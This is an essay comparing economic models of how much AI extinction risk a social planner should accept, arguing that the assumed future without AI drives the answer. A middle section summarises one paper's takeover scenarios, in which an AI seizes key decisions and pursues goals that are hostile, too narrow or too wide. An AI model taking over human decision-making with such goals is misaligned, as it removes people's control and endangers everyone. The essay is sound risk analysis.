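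The value of a shorter delay depends on how quickly safety improves. At McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year, AI risk would fall from 50% to zero in 50 years. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best choice would be to wait those 50 years, which would give a 95% chance of a good future. If each year instead removed 2% of the remaining AI risk, the first year's gain would be the same, but the best wait would be about 118 years. AI risk at launch would then be just under 5%, and the chance of a good future would be 85%.

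McAleese prefers *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Delaying both AI and the tools for making pathogens, while continuing work on vaccines and AI safety, would gain time without leaving people more exposed to pandemics. It would require more cooperation between countries than a race allows, and McAleese warns that war or worsening relations could make that cooperation much harder.

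## How far can the baseline alone change a model's answer?

A planner could accept all of Jones's assumptions about AI and doubt only his assumptions about the future without it. In one of Jones's scenarios, a successful launch immediately brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate to 0.5% a year. Utility has a ceiling (γ = 2), and the rate of impatience minus the birth rate is 1% a year. Jones's formula gives a value of 467 for this AI future and 325 for the baseline, so the cutoff, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept, is 1 − 325/467, or 30.4%.

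### One AI future, seven baselines

The table holds that AI future fixed and changes only what happens without AI. The "usual planner" column uses Jones's 1%. The other two columns lower it to 0% and −0.45%, the value in Jones's test of a more patient planner. Except for the 30.4% and 91.2% in Jones's row, the figures are new calculations from the formula. "Safe" AI carries no extinction risk by the time it arrives.

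| Future without AI now | Usual planner | Patient planner (0%) | Very patient planner (−0.45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No economic growth | 35.7% | 57.1% | 92.2% |
| Background risk of 0.1% a year, which AI would remove | 33.8% | 56.8% | 92.6% |
| Jones's baseline | 30.4% | 52.4% | 91.2% |
| Death rate of 0.8% a year instead of 1% | 22.3% | 40.1% | 86.0% |
| Safe AI ten years later | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
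| Death rate of 0.8%, and safe AI ten years later | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Safe AI one year later | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

For the usual planner, the highest cutoff is about 50 times the lowest, even though AI does the same thing in every row. Changing what AI does can matter much less. If AI brought growth of 10% a year instead of infinite wealth, Jones's cutoff would fall only from 30.4% to 29.0%.

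The baseline would also determine whether many AI researchers should favor a launch. Someone who puts the extinction risk at 10% should launch in the top four rows and refuse in the bottom three.

The AI future is worth 142 more than Jones's baseline, with 117 of that coming from the lower death rate and only 25 from infinite wealth. Changing the baseline's death rate therefore has the largest effect. Reducing it to 0.8% narrows the gap by 38, while assuming no growth without AI widens the gap by 25 and adding a background risk of 0.1% widens it by 16.

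A ten-year delay shrinks the gap from 142 to 29, because the planner still gets nearly all of AI's benefits. About two-thirds of the remaining gap comes from the years after AI arrives, when the population is still about 5% smaller than it would have been without the delay.

### Why the effects don't add up

Reducing the death rate to 0.8% lowers Jones's cutoff of 30.4% by 8 points, and having safe AI arrive in ten years lowers it by 24. Making both changes lowers it to 4.5%, a drop of about 26 points rather than 32, because the death rate without AI matters only for the ten years before safe AI arrives.

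A delay reduces the effect of the other assumptions for the same reason. Removing growth raises the cutoff by 5.3 points if AI never comes, but by only 0.2 points if safe AI comes in ten years. A background risk of 0.1% adds 3.4 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Assumptions about growth in the 22nd century therefore matter little to people who expect AI to arrive soon anyway.

When AI never arrives, the combined effect of the two changes is much closer to the sum of their separate effects. With no growth and a background risk of 0.1%, the cutoff is 38.8%, compared with the 39.2% that adding the separate effects would give.

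The effects of the assumptions can't be added together, but a planner who is unsure which baseline will hold can average the cutoffs. The future with AI is the same in every row, so the average of the cutoffs is the cutoff for the average baseline. Suppose an international agreement is equally likely to last ten years or to collapse after one, and AI is safe whenever it arrives. The cutoff is then halfway between 6.3% and 0.7%, or 3.5%.

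### What changes for a more patient planner

The choice between "later" and "never" as the baseline matters even more when the planner is more patient. The cutoff against never having AI triples, from 30.4% to 91.2%, while the cutoff against a ten-year delay falls from 6.3% to 4.9%. The difference comes from Jones's faster population growth, which a delay gives up for only ten years.

The other effects are hard to see when cutoffs are near 100%, so it helps to look at how much each change alters the value of the baseline itself.

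| Change to Jones's baseline | Usual planner | Very patient planner |
|---|---|---|
| No economic growth | 8% less | 12% less |
| Background risk of 0.1% a year | 5% less | 16% less |
| Death rate of 0.8% | 12% more | 59% more |
| Safe AI ten years later | 35% more | About 11 times as much |

Economic growth matters more than background risk for the usual planner, but less for the very patient one. This is because background risk removes people from the distant future, while growth helps mainly in the next century, before people get close to the ceiling.

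The death rate matters more than either, though most of its large effect for the very patient planner depends on Jones's assumption of a constant birth rate.

### A planner who would rather not build it

Growiec and Prettner put transformative AI up against a future without it and reach a much more cautious answer than Jones. They define transformative AI more strictly than most writers, as machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. (The paper appeared in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, according to the publication list of Growiec.)

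Their possible futures branch at four points, each with its own probability:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives within a given period
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions
- p₃: its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it later goes wrong and can't correct itself

Humanity is lost if the AI takes over with bad goals, or takes over with good ones and later goes wrong:

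p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of doom is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner expect growth to explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They also expect competition to push people into handing over those decisions, since a company that insists on human approval would lose to one that doesn't.

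They describe five ways a takeover could go wrong. An AI might not care about people at all. It might pursue too narrow a version of human wellbeing that leaves out fresh water, for instance. It might pursue too wide a version that includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. The side effects of fast growth might build up until they become lethal. The AI might also stop working after people have come to depend on it.

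Humanity survives in three scenarios. Without transformative AI, life continues much as now. With transformative AI but no takeover, growth is somewhat faster. If an AI takes over and its goals are good and stay good, people reach what Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia".

Growiec and Prettner assume that baseline consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever, a rate they take from historical data. After a takeover, consumption grows by 5% to 40% a year as computing power and robots accumulate. Neither scenario includes medical progress or background risk. Population affects the result only through the discount rate.

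In the main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The planner then prefers to build the AI only in these circumstances:

- If the whole risk comes at the moment of takeover, it must be below 0.28%. (One passage prints 0.0028%, but the paper's results table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.)
- If extinction is certain but comes later, it must be at least 196 years away.
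- If there is a 0.003% risk at takeover and a further risk of extinction 50 years later, that further risk must be below 1.2%.
- If the yearly danger keeps rising with consumption, the planner never builds the AI.

The first three results are nearly equivalent. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Welfare 50 years from now counts for about 22% as much as welfare today, so the planner tolerates a risk four or five times as large then.

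Few published estimates put the risk below 0.28%. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which Growiec and Prettner quote, is higher. On these assumptions, a planner with an ordinary person's aversion to risk would not build transformative AI. With log utility instead, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45%.

### Why 0.28% is so low

Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts almost no risk, mainly because the model assigns such a high value to life today. They set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive and measure all consumption in multiples of that minimum. Their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. That would match consumption of $47,000 a year if a person could survive on one dollar a year.

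With γ = 1.5, people today are already at 99.5% of the utility ceiling, so even explosive growth can barely raise their utility. A year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with Jones's figure of 6. That is about $20 million for a year of life, twice the value US agencies use for a whole life.

With a life-year worth 6 years of consumption, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 16%. If people needed $500 a year to survive instead of $1, the cutoff would be about 6%. The conclusion that the planner should refuse AI unless it is almost perfectly safe therefore depends heavily on a choice of units unrelated to AI.

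Changing the baseline while keeping their value of life gives an unusual ranking:

| Change to Growiec and Prettner's comparison | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| None: 1.75% growth without AI takeover | 0.28% |
| No growth | 0.38% |
| 5% growth | 0.17% |
| Background risk of 0.1% a year, which AI would remove | 3.5% |

Growth hardly matters because people are so close to the ceiling. A small background risk raises the cutoff twelvefold because, when life is so valuable, removing even a small chance of extinction is worth far more than any amount of money.

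Growiec and Prettner note that an AI that lowered background risk would be more attractive, but that AI might instead raise it, for example by designing pathogens. They consider the danger from AI several orders of magnitude greater than any background risk it could remove. If they are right about the danger, 3.5% is still far too low to justify building AI.

Medical advances could matter even more. If the AI in Growiec and Prettner's model also lowered the yearly death rate by half a percentage point, as Jones's does, and the planner counted everyone alive, the cutoff would rise from 0.28% to about 17%. Their model leaves out the benefit that most increases the risk Jones's planner will accept.

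In their results, greater patience can raise or lower the risk a planner accepts, depending on the ceiling. They explain that a more patient planner accepts more immediate risk because the benefits of explosive growth build up over a long time, and this holds in their results for log utility. But with γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the cutoff falls from 0.28% at a discount rate of 3% to 0.08% at a rate of 0.2%. Jones's cutoff falls in much the same way when AI brings wealth alone.

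They also ask how much consumption people should give up for safety if nobody can stop AI. Under log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, living standards would still return to today's level in about seven years. This result doesn't depend on what a future without AI looks like, because both futures being compared include AI.

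### What each model assumes

Published models fill in the baseline so differently that readers can't compare their cutoffs directly.

| Model | Growth without AI | Mortality | Population | Background risk | Does AI come later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (2023–24), second model | 2% a year | 1% a year for ever | Constant birth and death rates | None | Never |
| Jones (2025) | No future without AI | Same with and without safety spending | People alive today, with future generations as an option | None | AI comes anyway |
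| Houlden | 2% a year | As in Jones | Can grow faster while AI runs | Can form part of the discount rate | Never, or after a pause |
| Bostrom (2026) | None: quality of life stays the same | 1 in 40 a year, with some tests of higher and lower rates | People alive today only | Only through the death rate | Never in the simplest case, otherwise at a date people choose |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 2% a year in the simulation, or a halt | Not included | Not included | About 0.1% a year today, changing with technology | All technology comes sooner, later or never |
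| Gan | Only the value of AI services | Not included | Not included | None | Up to 12 months late, if the deadline holds |
| Sytsma (RAND) | 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with tools | Not included | Limits the number of researchers | None | No agents before 2045 |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1.75% a year | Not included | Only through the discount rate | None in the main case | Never |

When the alternative is never having AI, Bostrom finds that an extinction risk of up to 97% is worth taking, while Growiec and Prettner put the limit at 0.28%. Bostrom counts living people, who will all die within decades without AI, whereas Growiec and Prettner count a humanity that lives forever without AI and is already almost as well off as it can be. A 5% extinction risk would be easily acceptable in Bostrom's model and far too high in theirs. Neither result helps much in deciding whether people should wait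 ten years.

The models with the most careful treatment of delay leave out most of the rest of the economy. Gan's model, for example, leaves out hospitals and pandemics, so his results don't show how many people would die of other causes while a laboratory did safety research. The models with a full account of growth and mortality mostly assume a baseline in which AI never comes.

Corrections have also changed results about delay. Houlden reported in August 2025 that the code behind a table of best pause lengths had contained an error. It chose pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones, without checking all the alternatives. With the corrected code, some pause is best in cases where the published table showed none, so the table had understated the case for pausing.

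### Four tests for a baseline

A cutoff is useful only if the decision-maker can bring about the alternative it assumes. "Never" requires a permanent worldwide ban, which a company or country with a one-year lead can't impose. It should use the 0.7% cutoff in the bottom row of the first table instead.

Even that figure depends on the AI being safe when it arrives. If a rival would launch an AI with a 10% extinction risk a year later, the cutoff for launching now would be about 10.5%. When a planner has several real alternatives, launching AI is worthwhile only if it is better than the best of them.

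The baseline should use the same forecasts as the AI future, except where AI itself would change them. A modeller who expects birth rates to fall or chips to get cheaper should expect this in both futures. For example, a background risk belongs in the baseline alone only if the modeller can explain how AI would remove it.

Forecasts can also differ because people respond to the policy. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whether or not a regulator limits what a laboratory does with it, but acknowledges that a laboratory allowed to use only a small share of its chips for research might buy more chips to regain its speed. That would change how long the delay lasts and how much people lose from it.

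**It gives AI no credit for gains that would come anyway.** Jones's comparison gives AI too much credit if ordinary medicine would have achieved part of the fall in the death rate without AI, as in the 0.8% row of the first table.

Growiec and Prettner make a similar but less obvious mistake. In their decision tree, transformative AI that stays under human control raises growth above its ordinary rate, but in their calculations the baseline grows by 1.75% a year whether or not people have that AI. For a planner deciding whether to let AI take over, the right baseline is the faster-growing one. Using it changes the answer very little with their value of life, as the 5% row shows, but could change it by several percentage points with Jones's value.

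The opposite mistake is to include gains in the baseline that depend on the AI it leaves out. A modeller would do this by using a current official growth forecast to represent a world without any AI.

Jones varies risk aversion (γ), the growth AI brings, AI's effect on mortality and the planner's patience, but growth without AI is 2% and the death rate without it is 1% in every case. Growiec and Prettner vary risk aversion, the discount rate and growth after a takeover, and describe their results as robust, but they always set baseline growth at 1.75%. Neither paper reports results under a different baseline, so neither shows how much of the answer comes from the baseline.

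Gan handles his benchmark path better. The full-speed path in the main scenario takes 18 months. The forecasts he cites have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. He therefore also tries 36 months in his model of a two-country agreement. The agreement lasts about as long as in the main scenario, but pausing removes less risk.

A rival baseline can be simple. Jones's result would be much harder to misread if it were stated as "a 30.4% risk is acceptable if AI never comes otherwise, and 6.3% if a safe version would come in ten years".
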